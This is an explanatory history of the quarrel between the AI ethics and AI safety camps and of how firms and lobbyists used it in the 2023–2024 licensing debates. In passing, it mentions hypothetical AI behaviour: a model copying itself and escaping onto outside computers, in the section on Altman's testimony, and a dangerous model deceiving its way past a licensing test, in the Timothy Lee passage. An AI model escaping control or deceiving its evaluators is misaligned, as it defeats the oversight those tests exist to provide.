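# How industry and opponents of regulation used the split between AI ethics and AI safety

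## The two camps and their quarrel in 2023

AI ethics and AI safety are two fields of research and advocacy that deal with the harm artificial intelligence can do. The AI ethics camp works mainly on harms AI causes now, such as discrimination, surveillance and labour abuses. The AI safety camp works mainly on preventing highly capable AI from causing catastrophes, meaning mass casualties or comparable damage. The extreme case is human extinction or permanent ruin, which its members call existential risk. Both camps want governments to regulate AI and have pressed for laws in the United States and the European Union since 2023. They have also quarrelled in public since then about which dangers deserve lawmakers' time, and firms and lobbyists have repeated each camp's criticisms of the other for their own purposes.

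The AI ethics camp grew out of studies of systems already in use. *Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, 2026) traces it to findings such as the unequal error rates of face-analysis software and a hospital algorithm that referred too few Black patients. Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who lost her job at Google in a dispute over a critical paper, founded the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which according to *Communications of the ACM* aims for AI research free of big technology firms' influence. Emily Bender, a linguist, and Margaret Mitchell, who once led ethical AI research at Google, belong to the same circle. This camp wants rules that apply where the harm happens. Under such rules, a bank or employer that uses software to sort applicants would first have to study whom the software might hurt (an impact assessment). It would also have to answer for algorithmic discrimination,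 meaning unlawful differences in how an automated system treats people of protected groups, and would be liable to the people it injures.

Roytburg and Miller's *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) traces the AI safety camp to the philosophers Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, and to effective altruism, a movement that treats preventing extinction as a moral priority. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, pioneers of the methods behind modern AI, became the camp's most prominent voices in 2023. Its organisations include the Future of Life Institute, which the physicist Max Tegmark co-founded, and Dan Hendrycks's Center for AI Safety. The camp wants to regulate frontier models, the most capable general systems of their time. It wants developers to test these models for dangerous abilities and to report the results and any accidents to government. It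 also wants limits on training or releasing the riskiest models.

Part of the safety camp works inside the companies that such rules would bind. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) assembled 1,780 AI safety papers for *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, and their list of contributing organisations included Anthropic, DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI as well as university centres and nonprofits. These ties to the companies contributed to much of the suspicion that followed.

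### From the pause letter to the extinction statement

The two camps disliked each other before 2023, though few people outside the field had noticed. In *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, Häggström (2024), a mathematician who places himself mostly on the safety side, recalls the computer scientist Scott Aaronson telling an audience in November 2022 that the two communities "despise each other".

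In *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter published by the Future of Life Institute on 22 March 2023, researchers and executives asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months. They wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not stop. They also called for lasting rules: new regulators, tracking of highly capable systems and large pools of computing power, watermarks to distinguish synthetic media from real media, an auditing system, and liability for harm. More than 31,000 people eventually signed. The first work cited in the letter's notes was "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper in which Bender, Gebru, Mitchell and Angelina McMillan-Major had criticised the environmental impact and built-in biases of large language models, the systems behind chatbots.

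Those four answered on 31 March. In DAIR's *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, they called the harms "real and present", blamed the people and corporations that deploy automated systems, and argued that regulators should concentrate on transparency, accountability and exploitative labour practices. As quoted in Fox Business's *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*, they endorsed several of the letter's recommendations and noted that they had themselves proposed watermarking in 2021, but objected that "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed such measures. PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development* quotes them at greater length on what they wanted lawmakers to address instead: exploited workers and "massive data theft", the spread of synthetic media, and the concentration of power in a few hands.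 Mitchell was blunter, saying that "ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have" in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*.

The Future of Life Institute replied the same day in its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter* (2023). Its staff denied being indifferent to present harms, called the two sets of problems "not mutually exclusive", and listed measures against present harms that the institute had supported, including the EU's AI Act and the US Federal Trade Commission's action on misleading AI claims. Within ten days, each side had publicly agreed with some of the other's rules, but the coverage focused on their dispute.

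In May, Hinton left Google to warn the public about digital intelligence. Asked on CNN about earlier whistleblowers, he claimed that Gebru's concerns were not as "existential". A coalition responded in a letter hosted by the advocacy group Free Press, rejecting the idea that "only wealthy white men get to decide what constitutes an existential threat". The coalition wrote that technology had always been an existential threat to marginalised communities.

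On 30 May, the Center for AI Safety released its *Statement on AI Risk*, a single sentence that ranks the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority. Goudarzi (2023), in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, counted more than 350 signatories, including Hinton, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. The LessWrong post *Statement on AI Extinction* (2023) adds Dario Amodei of Anthropic and notes that no executive from Meta signed. In the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release*, Hendrycks asked industry and governments to confront extinction risk while also addressing immediate risks such as misinformation. The pause letter had asked the laboratories to stop something, but the extinction statement proposes no rule, so the three heads of leading laboratories who signed it could do so without accepting any particular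 regulation.

### The charge in both directions

The distraction charge is the claim that attention to one kind of AI risk draws attention and rules away from the other. The four "Stochastic Parrots" authors wrote that it is "dangerous to distract ourselves with a fantasized AI-enabled utopia or apocalypse" (quoted in Axbom 2023). As Roytburg and Miller lay out the reasoning, talent, funding and attention are finite, so whatever goes to an improbable future disaster is lost to people whom AI systems already hurt, and those people must wait for justice until someone has dealt with the speculative risk.

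Some critics go further and allege intent. Häggström cites the computer scientist Joanna Bryson and an *Atlantic* article titled "AI doomerism is a decoy" as suggesting that people raise extinction in order to distract, which he calls a conspiracy theory. This allegation requires evidence that someone intends to distract. The claim that talk of extinction crowds out other concerns does not, because crowding out can happen even if everyone is sincere, and researchers have since tried to measure it.

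The reverse charge is harder to find stated outright. Tegmark came close when an interviewer asked about dangers such as biometric surveillance, answering that once humanity is extinct, "all these other issues cease to even matter". Hinton told *Rolling Stone* that a takeover by digital intelligence was "a more serious threat to humanity than bias and discrimination", but added in the same sentence that bias and discrimination are happening now and need urgent attention. Häggström complained in 2024 that Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres had quoted Hinton without that second half. Silva and Oduro printed the same shortened version in November 2026.

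Both remarks rank the dangers without asking the other camp to be quiet. Häggström, a candid partisan, had expected to find the two sides accusing each other equally, but concluded that calls for the other side to step back come "overwhelmingly from the AI ethics camp". Arnold and Toner (2024), in *AI Regulation's Champions Can Seize Common Ground—or Be Swept Aside*, spread the blame more evenly, writing that many people who fear catastrophe downplay or ignore existing harms as trivial by comparison. A lobbyist who wants to dismiss a discrimination bill as a sideshow can use a ranking just as well as a demand for silence.

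### Was there ever a schism?

In a July 2023 blog post, whose opening OODA Loop reprinted, Bender rejected the usual term "schism" because it implies that "such a whole once existed", which Bender argued it never did. The history supports the objection. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2023), in *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural*, trace the ethics side to research on algorithmic bias, critical theory and the social study of science, and the safety side to mid-century problems in control theory and, later, to a community set on reducing existential risk. They add that in many cases the two sides have barely dealt with each other. Outsiders therefore had no common programme to break up, but they could use the gap that already existed.

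The size of the gap between the two camps depends on how it is measured. Roytburg and Miller studied 6,442 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025 and found that 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one camp. Yet 51% of authors with at least two papers had published work that touched both. The second figure overstates the overlap, because the method sorted papers by keywords, and one keyword from the other side's list was enough to make an author "mixed". Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh read 3,550 titles and abstracts and found differences of subject (unfair automated decisions on one side, misspecified or uncontrollable systems on the other), but also shared worries about opaque models, unreliable benchmarks and weak governance.

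The two camps agree on more rules than the tone of their 2023 quarrel suggests. Arnold and Toner list measures that each camp could support for its own reasons: independent audits, a public system for tracking AI incidents, disclosure of training data and test results, clear liability, and more expertise inside government. Half of these were already in the pause letter. In October 2023 the Future of Life Institute and Encode Justice, a youth advocacy group, wrote a joint letter asking for three US policies to address both present and future harms. The camps' remaining disagreement is about facts. According to Bristow and colleagues, a question near its root is whether anyone will build AI that people cannot control. The safety camp mostly expects this, while the ethics camp thinks the chance is negligible for the foreseeable future. People who disagree about this will rank the same bills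 differently, even if they would vote for all of them.

Some writers count more than two camps. Schneier on Security's *The A.I. Wars Have Three Factions, and They All Crave Power* (2023) sorts the participants by vocabulary. Some talk about safety, others about ethics, and others about security or economics. Häggström adds a third group to the original two, the accelerationists, who think the greatest danger is that caution and regulation will slow AI down, and notes that people have proposed every possible alliance of two groups against the third. At a public debate in Toronto in June 2023, the accelerationist Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, joined Melanie Mitchell, whom Häggström counts among the AI ethicists, in arguing against Bengio and Tegmark that AI poses no existential threat.

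### What a third party can do with the quarrel

That seating plan shows how the quarrel could help someone who wants no rules. When a legislature takes up a bill on catastrophic risk, an opponent can cite respected researchers who call the risk a fantasy and say the real harms lie elsewhere. When the next bill concerns discrimination, the same opponent can call it a distraction from the dangers that matter, or return to the usual complaint about red tape. Each camp wants regulation aimed at a better target, but an opponent can quote its criticism of a bill and leave out the regulation it wants instead. That criticism carries more weight than a company's own objections because it comes from people who want AI regulated.

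Arnold and Toner warned in August 2024 that the two camps, by attacking each other, were "helping clear the field for tech lobbyists". Their examples come from people friendly to neither camp. One technology executive wanted no regulation until there was actual harm, "not imaginary scenarios", and a venture capitalist's manifesto listed both "existential risk" and "tech ethics" under the heading "The Enemy".

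A third party that wants particular rules can use the quarrel differently, by borrowing selectively from either camp. Bristow and colleagues set out several ways in which a large AI company can gain from talk of extinction. Such talk advertises the product's power, can justify requirements that an established firm can afford and a small rival cannot, and lets the firm ask for regulation of machines that do not exist yet without mentioning copyright, privacy or pay in its existing business. The licensing proposals of 2023 drew these suspicions. Researchers in the ethics camp hold that harm arises from how and where people use a system, and a developer could also quote them to argue that the law should bind the hospital or employer, not the model's maker. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh use the phrase "rhetorical cover" for invoking the other community's concerns without changing one's own priorities.

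### Four questions for every case

Suspicion is easy, and researchers, executives, lobbyists and governors all use the same few sentences about distraction. Four questions help to tell the cases apart.

1. Who borrowed which camp's argument? A borrower here is a party outside the camp, such as a company, an investor, a trade group or a politician.
2. Did the borrower back the rules that camp wanted?
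3. Did a decision-maker, meaning someone with power over the law, repeat the argument?
4. Did a legal text change, whether by amendment, deletion, veto or delay?

Borrowing a camp's argument does not prove bad faith. An investor may sincerely think that extinction is far-fetched, that discrimination is serious, and that existing law handles discrimination well enough. An executive who signs a statement about extinction may fear extinction; Hinton and Bengio signed the same statement with no AI company to protect. It therefore matters which rules a person supports. Someone who cites present harms against a safety bill and then supports an anti-discrimination bill has acted consistently with that concern. If they oppose both bills, the argument looks like one of convenience, though opposition to all regulation can also be sincere.

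Repeating an argument also doesn't prove that it had an effect. A legislator who has already decided to vote no, because of costs at home or fear of Chinese competition, will use whatever respectable argument is available. *AI going rogue?* (Bareis, Ackerl and Heil 2026) recounts how Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated the Center for AI Safety's warning about extinction in a speech to the European Parliament in September 2023. The speech shows that the argument reached the top of the Commission. To show that it changed the AI Act, one would need a provision that later changed in line with the warning, and some reason to think that ordinary bargaining between governments, parliament and industry would not have changed it anyway.

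## OpenAI, Microsoft and the call for licences, 2023

Two weeks before Sam Altman signed the extinction statement, he asked the US Senate to make companies like his apply for a licence. Altman runs OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. Under licensing, a developer needs government permission before building or releasing certain AI models. Many in the AI safety camp wanted some check of this kind on the riskiest systems. Critics replied within days that Altman wanted regulation to serve as a moat, a barrier that protects an established firm from competitors.

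### What Altman proposed

On 16 May 2023 a Senate Judiciary subcommittee heard Altman, Christina Montgomery of IBM, and Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University who had signed the pause letter. According to the transcript in Digital Watch's *Oversight of AI* (2023), Senator John Kennedy asked each of them for two or three rules they would impose if they were "queen or king for a day". Altman proposed a new agency that would license "any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and could take the licence away. He would also require developers to meet safety standards based on tests for dangerous capabilities, such as whether a model can copy itself and escape onto outside computers. Experts independent of both the company and the agency would audit the results.

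Senator Jon Ossoff pressed Altman on where to set the threshold for needing a licence. Altman said the easiest measure was the amount of computing power used in training, though the threshold would have to change as algorithms became more efficient. He preferred one based on what a model can do, and gave two impromptu examples: manipulating people's beliefs and helping to create new biological agents. He wanted lighter rules for start-ups, independent researchers and open-source developers working below the threshold. He told Senator Mazie Hirono that the licence was for the approach to artificial general intelligence, a system with something like the full range of human abilities, rather than for "what these models are capable of today". On that reading, OpenAI's own GPT-4, then the most capable model on the market, would not have needed a licence.

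The written version was softer. In *Testimony before the U.S. Senate*, Altman (2023) asked the government to consider "licensing or registration requirements" above a "crucial threshold of capabilities". The "or" matters because registration only informs a government that a model exists, while licensing lets it refuse permission. Altman also declined to join the call for a pause, telling Senator Josh Hawley that audits and safety standards mattered more than a pause of fixed length. He had adopted the safety camp's tests and its concern with future capabilities, but not the pause, which was the demand that would have hurt his company most at the time.

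### Microsoft, the July paper and the senators

Microsoft, which had invested billions of dollars in OpenAI and built the supercomputer that trained its models, backed the idea nine days later. *Governing AI* (Smith, 2023), by Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, endorsed Altman's call by name and asked for a new regulator to run the scheme. Smith wrote that a licence might require advance notice of large training runs, a risk assessment, testing by experts inside and outside the company, and monitoring after release. He went further than Altman by proposing licences for the datacentres on which powerful models run. Their operators would have to secure the building and the network and, in sensitive cases, know who their customers were, as banks must under money-laundering rules.

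Smith left the AI ethics camp's main concern, the use of software to sort people, largely to existing law. He wrote that discrimination is already illegal when a bank uses AI to decide who gets a mortgage, and that in many such areas "we don't need new laws and regulations". Agencies, he said, needed more money and AI expertise to enforce the laws they had. He also supported a public register of high-risk systems, and federal purchasing rules that would make suppliers attest to a risk-management standard. But his new binding controls were mostly for the models and datacentres, plus safety brakes for AI that runs power grids and water systems.

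*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), published in July, made the fullest case for licences. It had 24 authors from universities, think tanks and companies. Four listed an affiliation with OpenAI, two with Google DeepMind and one with Microsoft, but they noted that authorship did not imply agreement with every claim or an employer's endorsement. They wanted standards for the most capable models, reporting that lets regulators see what developers are doing, and some means of enforcement, for which licences were one option. An ordinary regulator punishes a company after it breaks a rule, whereas a licensing agency checks first, as happens with aircraft, medicines and banks. The paper distinguished a licence to deploy a model widely from a licence to develop it, and suggested that the second might also be necessary because thieves can steal a model before its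 release. Its authors also thought it was too early to impose licences on the systems of 2023.

Blumenthal, the Democrat who chaired the subcommittee, and Hawley, its senior Republican, announced their Bipartisan Framework for a US AI Act on 8 September 2023. According to Inside Global Tech (2023), Blumenthal hoped to have a detailed proposal by the end of the year. CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, lists the framework's five pillars. The first is a licensing regime under an independent oversight body, and the others cover legal accountability for harms, national security, transparency, and the protection of consumers and children. *Certified Safe* (2024), a study of approval rules for AI, quotes the conditions for a licence: risk management, testing before deployment, data governance and reports of adverse incidents.

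The senators proposed a broader licence than Altman had. According to DailyAI's *Senators propose licensing for powerful or “high risk” AI models* (2023), which quotes their framework, it would cover "sophisticated general purpose AI models (e.g. GPT-4)" and models for high-risk uses such as facial recognition. It therefore included OpenAI's current product and one of the ethics camp's oldest concerns. The framework would also let people sue companies that breach privacy or violate civil rights, according to Crowell & Moring's *Oversight of AI*, and it stated that Section 230, the law that shields internet platforms from liability for their users' posts, does not protect AI. Hawley had pushed for a right to sue at the hearing, where he asked "Why don't we just let people sue you?" and said that agencies usually end up under the control of the companies they watch.

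### How a licence could protect the firms that hold one

Regulatory capture occurs when regulation is steered towards the interests of the firms it ought to govern. It does not require bribery or dishonest officials. A licence can favour established companies in several ways, the simplest of which is cost.

Some of the cost of obeying a rule grows with a company's size, but much of it does not. Writing a safety case, hiring auditors, securing a building and employing lawyers to deal with an agency cost roughly the same whether a developer has a thousand customers or a hundred million. The table uses made-up figures to show how one such cost would fall on two imaginary developers.

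| Illustrative yearly figures | Large developer | Small developer |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $5 billion | $50 million |
| Profit before licensing, at 20% of revenue | $1 billion | $10 million |
| Fixed cost of the licence | $20 million | $20 million |
| Licence cost as a share of revenue | 0.4% | 40% |
| Profit after licensing | $980 million | a loss of $10 million |

The licence barely affects the large developer, but the small one must raise its prices, find an investor to cover its losses, or leave the market. If it leaves, the large developer may win its customers and recover more than the $20 million, so an incumbent can gain from a rule that costs it money.

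It also matters who decides which abilities count as dangerous, how to test for them and what score is a pass. In 2023 most of the people who knew how to do this worked for the companies. Smith offered Microsoft's "specialized knowledge" to help governments set the threshold. When Kennedy asked whether Altman would be qualified to administer the rules, Altman said that he loved his current job but would be happy to recommend people. It is reasonable for companies to help, since a regulator that refused to learn from developers would write bad tests. But a company that helps to write a test will probably find that its own practices fit it easily, while a rival with a different design may not. Blumenthal, a former state attorney general, warned that a new agency without its own scientific expertise would find the companies running "circles" around it.

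Developers of open models would find it hardest to comply with a licence of the kind Smith described. They publish a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, so that anyone can download, alter and run it. The licence requires monitoring after release and, for the most powerful models, a licensed datacentre. A company that sells access through its own servers can watch its users and withdraw a model, but one that has given away the weights can do neither. A rule that requires monitoring and recall might therefore prohibit open release without mentioning it, and would leave OpenAI's way of doing business untouched. Competition from open models was a commercial concern in May 2023. Techdirt's *Sam Altman Wants The Government To Build Him A Moat* quoted a leaked memo in which Luke Sernau, a Google engineer, wrote that neither Google nor OpenAI had a lasting advantage and that open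 source was "lapping" them.

A licence could protect established companies from new competitors. That would depend on the threshold, the tests and the agency, and no one had written any of these down.

### Critics with different reasons

The critics of licensing make an odd coalition, and several of them would have disliked each other's remedies.

Sarah Myers West, managing director of the AI Now Institute, a research group in the ethics camp, worried mainly that a licence would take the place of accountability to the people a system injures. She told The Verge that licensing could become a "superficial checkbox exercise", in which companies would say that they had a licence and knew the harms, then carry on without facing "any real liability" when their systems failed. She would have been content with a heavier burden on OpenAI, and she preferred the direction of the EU's AI Act, then taking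 shape, which would ban some uses outright.

Myers West also accused industry figures of postponing accountability by talking about artificial general intelligence. Altman's answer to Hirono fits that description, but the hearing as a whole fits it less well, because senators spent most of it on jobs, elections, copyright, children and privacy. Ossoff asked about police seeking warrants based on a model's predictions. Marcus had to point out that Altman had not named his worst fear, and Altman said near the end that most of the time had gone to current risks and that this was appropriate.

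Not everyone in the ethics camp rejected licensing. Margaret Mitchell, who co-wrote "Stochastic Parrots", told The Verge that she could imagine a licence for individual developers who train models above some threshold. She worked at Hugging Face, which hosts open models. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, had just compared a licence to train models with a licence to write code. Emad Mostaque of Stability AI, another firm built on open models, said that regulation "invariably favours incumbents". Delangue and Mostaque had commercial interests at stake, but they may still have been right about competition.

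Two Princeton computer scientists, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, doubted that licensing would reduce risk at all. In *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks*, posted on AI as Normal Technology on 10 June 2023, they treated it as a non-proliferation policy, like controls on nuclear weapons, and argued that it "only benefits incumbents". They thought that governments could not enforce it and that concentrating AI in a few companies would create new dangers, since a flaw in one dominant model would spread to everything built on it. But a rule that no one can enforce will not keep competitors out, so licensing could benefit incumbents only if it stopped firms that obey the law and missed the people it was meant to stop, which is possible but needs to be shown.

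In *Congress shouldn't rush into regulating AI*, published in Understanding AI, the journalist Timothy Lee drew on the safety camp's own reasoning to argue that a system dangerous enough to need a licence might be good enough at deception to pass the test for one. He also noted that Altman had not explained how his scheme would work, and suggested waiting a year or two.

Andrew Ng and Yann LeCun thought the fear itself was false or inflated. Ng, a co-founder of the research team Google Brain who now backs AI start-ups, told the *Australian Financial Review* in October 2023 that some large technology companies were stoking fear of extinction to avoid competing with open source. LeCun, in a post on X, accused Altman, Hassabis and Amodei of trying to capture regulation of the industry. His employer, Meta, was giving away the weights of its Llama models at the time, so it had as clear an interest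 in the debate as OpenAI did. This version of the charge concerns what people believe, so it is harder to prove than the effect of fixed costs shown in the table above, which is the same whether or not Altman fears extinction.

Techdirt, a technology news blog, pointed out that executives had asked for regulation before, as Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook did in 2018, and that large firms often welcome rules once they fear newcomers. It did not allege a plot, and it allowed that some rules might be sensible. It also complained that "AI Doomers" dwelt on science fiction and neglected the harm badly designed algorithms were already doing, much as the ethics camp does when it calls AI safety a distraction.

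In *Congress should not create Sam Altman's regulatory moat for AI*, the free-market campaign group Americans for Prosperity made the moat argument part of a wider case against new AI laws. It warned that compliance costs would deter new firms and that start-ups would avoid growing past the size at which those costs began. It also feared that officials would use licences to control speech, for instance by refusing one to a conservative chatbot. It argued that AI was not a "wild west", because four federal agencies, including the civil-rights enforcers at the Justice Department and the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, had just promised to apply existing law to automated systems. The group thus used the agencies' work on present harms as a reason to pass nothing new. It showed no interest in the ethics camp's other demands and also dismissed the EU's AI Act.

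The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen applied the economist Bruce Yandle's phrase "bootleggers and Baptists" to supporters of AI regulation in *Why AI Will Save the World*, an essay of June 2023. Baptists supported bans on alcohol because they thought drinking was wrong, and bootleggers supported them because they profited from illegal sales. Andreessen argued that people who sincerely fear AI are the Baptists, that executives who want protection from start-ups and open source are the bootleggers, and that the bootleggers usually win. He added that some apparent Baptists are paid to warn about AI. His later manifesto attacked both the ethics and safety camps.

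The phrase "bootleggers and Baptists" describes how sincere people can help pass a law that serves someone else, but this pattern doesn't show whether the law is bad. Most safety rules benefit somebody. Makers of approved medicines, for example, profit from the ban on unapproved ones. Some opponents of regulation also stand to profit, and an investor in AI start-ups who campaigns against it is poorly placed to criticise others for mixed motives.

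### The case for the backers

Supporters of licensing answered the objection about cost by pointing to the threshold, below which a developer would not need a licence. Carnegie Endowment (2025) put the number of frontier developers in the United States at five to ten, each spending hundreds of millions or billions of dollars on its systems. The small developer in the table would spend far less than that, and so would pay nothing for licensing. Altman told the Senate that the pressure should be on "us" and on Google. He also said that one danger of a new agency was that it could impose burdens only a large company could carry.

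A threshold works well for most small firms but less well for challengers. A start-up that wants to catch OpenAI must eventually build a model above the threshold. Even then the fixed cost looks modest, since the illustrative $20 million adds 4% to the cost of a model that takes $500 million to train. Chips and electricity are a much greater obstacle. Delay while an agency decides could still hurt a challenger, as could a test designed around another company's system, and a threshold prevents neither. It also does not help a company such as Meta, which can afford to build models above the threshold and wants to release their weights.

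Many backers of licences also had no AI products to sell. Marcus, a critic of OpenAI, wanted a review before wide release, like the one American regulators require for new medicines. He had also warned the senators about regulatory capture, in which a government appears to act and "we just keep out the little players". Jason Matheny, head of the RAND Corporation, a policy research institute, had also called for licences in Senate testimony. The July paper had 24 authors, most of whom worked for no AI company. It cited an American survey from April 2023 that found 70% support for a regulator that approves certain AI systems in advance. Andreessen would call these people Baptists, perhaps rightly, but he would then be conceding that there is a case for licences apart from the companies' interest in them.

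Anderljung and colleagues also wrote that regulation can strengthen incumbents and that its designers should try to prevent this. They suggested subsidies for smaller developers, and waiting periods before former regulators may work for the firms they regulated. Jess Whittlestone, one of the paper's lead authors, called the anti-competitive criticism reasonable in the Centre for Long-Term Resilience's *Paper launch*. She still thought that some form of licence would probably be necessary, but wanted it combined with competition rules and with liability that applies even when a developer has met every condition. This answers Myers West's objection almost point for point, including the phrase "tick box", so the two camps could have agreed on a text on this question. The Blumenthal–Hawley framework combined a licence with lawsuits in much the same way.

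IBM's testimony is evidence against the view that incumbents naturally want licences. IBM was one of the world's largest technology companies, yet Montgomery told Senator Lindsey Graham that she did not think a new agency was necessary, and would say only "potentially" to licences for some tools. IBM wanted "precision regulation", which *Sam Altman pleads with Congress to regulate ‘increasingly powerful’ A.I. systems* (O'Brien, 2023) describes as rules for particular uses of AI in place of rules for the technology itself. Montgomery defended this position partly in the ethics camp's terms, saying that a new agency should not slow down action on "real risks right now". She also asked for impact assessments, disclosure of training data and strict rules for the riskiest uses, all of which that camp wants. IBM sells AI to other businesses and had no equivalent of ChatGPT. Large firms seem to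 favour the rules that least affect how they make money, and this explains the hearing better than a general desire for barriers to competition.

### Testing the moat explanation

OpenAI's argument for licences reached decision-makers, but Congress passed no licensing law. Graham repeated the case for a licence at the hearing, and Blumenthal and Hawley wrote one into their framework. AGORA's *Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act* (2023), an entry in a database of AI legislation, records their plan as proposed and not enacted. The Institute for Law & AI's *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models* concludes that a comprehensive licensing programme would need new legislation, so the president could not simply have created one. The lack of a law is little evidence of what Altman wanted, but it does mean that no federal AI licence shut out OpenAI's competitors.

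OpenAI's conduct in Europe is more revealing. In June 2023 *Time* magazine published documents showing that OpenAI had lobbied EU officials in 2022 to keep general-purpose systems such as GPT-3 out of the AI Act's "high risk" class, which carried the heaviest duties. The company argued that GPT-3 was not high-risk in itself but could be used in high-risk ways. This argument resembles the ethics camp's view that harm depends on use, but OpenAI used it to seek lighter duties for developers. The text the European Parliament adopted in June 2023 did not treat such models as high-risk by default, and placed a shorter list of duties on their makers. Eight days after his Senate testimony, Altman told an audience in London that OpenAI might have to leave the EU if it could not comply with the Act, a remark he withdrew within days.

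Critics took this for hypocrisy, and it does look bad, but it counts against the moat explanation as much as for it. The European rules would have imposed large fixed costs on anyone offering a general-purpose model. By the table's figures, a company that wanted a moat should have welcomed them, but OpenAI asked for weaker rules. Its two positions are easier to reconcile if it accepted strict rules for models that did not exist yet and resisted them for the ones it was selling. Altman had said as much to Hirono. The lobbying papers also date from before ChatGPT, when OpenAI was a much smaller business, so they are weak evidence of what the company thought in May 2023. They concern where in the chain from developer to user the law should apply, and they do not show anyone using the risk of extinction to oppose a rule on discrimination.

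Two years later Altman had changed his position. *Sam Altman urges lawmakers against regulations that could ‘slow down’ U.S* (Goldman, 2025) reports that he returned to the Senate on 8 May 2025 for a hearing about competition with China and asked for "sensible regulation" that "does not slow us down". *The Washington Post* reported that he called a requirement for government approval before release "disastrous" for the American lead. Goldman noticed that he barely touched on AI safety, which he had mentioned dozens of times in 2023. In 2023 he had also warned that an agency he supported might let China overtake American industry, but by 2025 that danger had become the main consideration.

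OpenAI dropped its support for licences while its rivals, including Chinese and open-source ones, were growing stronger. A company that had planned to use licences as protection from competitors would hardly have done that, which undercuts some of the stronger accusations from 2023. Altman may have meant what he said in 2023 and changed his mind as the politics and his business changed. He may instead have supported a distant rule because it required nothing of him at the time and earned him a friendly hearing. The public record does not show which explanation is right. The second is closer to what Myers West feared, since talk of future licences would then have won goodwill without creating any obligation.

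Microsoft has been more consistent, at least in what Smith says. Nolan (2026), in *Microsoft's Brad Smith on Washington's AI policy*, reports that a presidential order in June 2026 set up a voluntary review of new models before release and expressly avoided a licensing system. That same month the Commerce Department used export-control law to force Anthropic to withdraw two of its models over a cybersecurity risk, and weeks later officials pressed OpenAI to limit the launch of another. Smith agreed that the government should act on such a risk and that someone should assess frontier models before release. But he complained that companies now faced "regulation without transparent or complete rules", because officials had only a tool that Congress had designed for another purpose.

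## The lobbying campaign in Washington, 2023–2024

When Senators Blumenthal and Hawley published their AI licensing plan in September 2023, some senators were listening to people who feared an AI catastrophe. Eight months later, Politico reported that companies trying to block strict safety rules "seem to be winning". Politico had investigated AI lobbying twice in that time, and the ethics camp's complaint that catastrophic risk was a distraction came up in the debate around both articles.

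### Advisers in congressional offices

Politico's first investigation, in October 2023, concerned Open Philanthropy, a major funder of work on catastrophic risk. Most of the foundation's money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. Politico found that it was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows, or temporary policy advisers, in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington* (Lazzaro, 2023) describes where the fellows worked. Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, relied on Senators Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young for AI legislation. Each had one of these fellows working on AI or a closely related issue. So did Blumenthal, whose fellow had come straight from OpenAI. Others worked at the Departments of Defense, State and Homeland Security.

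The arrangement was legal because a 1970 law lets nonprofits pay for such staff. The Horizon Institute, one of the organisations that placed fellows, started with $2.9 million from Open Philanthropy, according to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*.

Politico wrote that critics feared the resulting focus on long-term risks would "divert Congress from more immediate rules that would tie the hands of tech firms". Prominent critics included the ethics researchers Deborah Raji, who studies how to audit AI systems, and Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a Brown University computer scientist who had advised the White House on technology policy. Both accused the safety camp of pushing speculative risks for ideological reasons and drawing attention away from harms such as algorithmic bias.

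Lazzaro saw the fellowships as "Silicon Valley forces" trying to sway officials from the inside. That is understandable, since Blumenthal had an adviser from OpenAI and Open Philanthropy had ties to OpenAI and Anthropic. But Lazzaro was treating the donors and the technology industry as a single interest, and over the next few months IBM and Meta worked to defeat the kind of rules that the donors' network favoured. The fellows' influence is also hard to trace. Blumenthal proposed licences while he had a fellow in his office, but Young, who also had one, told Politico the following spring that he was wary of constraining innovation.

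### One forum, two conclusions

More than 150 experts spoke at the AI Insight Forums that Schumer and his three colleagues held in the autumn of 2023. The speakers were a broader mix than at the 2023 and 2024 hearings of Blumenthal's subcommittee, where participants overwhelmingly represented the technology industry, according to Leach's *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026). The second forum covered innovation and staying ahead of China. According to the Washington Examiner's *Organizer of AI ‘pause’ letter warns Congress is not moving fast enough*, Marc Andreessen and Venkatasubramanian both attended, and Venkatasubramanian told VentureBeat that the mood was positive but that he wanted more time on the specifics of frameworks.

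The eighth forum, on 6 December, was titled "Risk, Alignment, and Guarding Against Doomsday Scenarios". The US Senate's *Statements From The Eighth Bipartisan Senate Forum On Artificial Intelligence* lists Bengio among the speakers, along with executives from OpenAI and Anthropic. It also lists Janet Haven, who ran the research institute Data & Society, and Martin Casado, a partner at Andreessen's investment firm, Andreessen Horowitz. Haven belonged to the ethics camp and Casado invested in AI companies, but both told the senators that predictions of doom lacked evidence.

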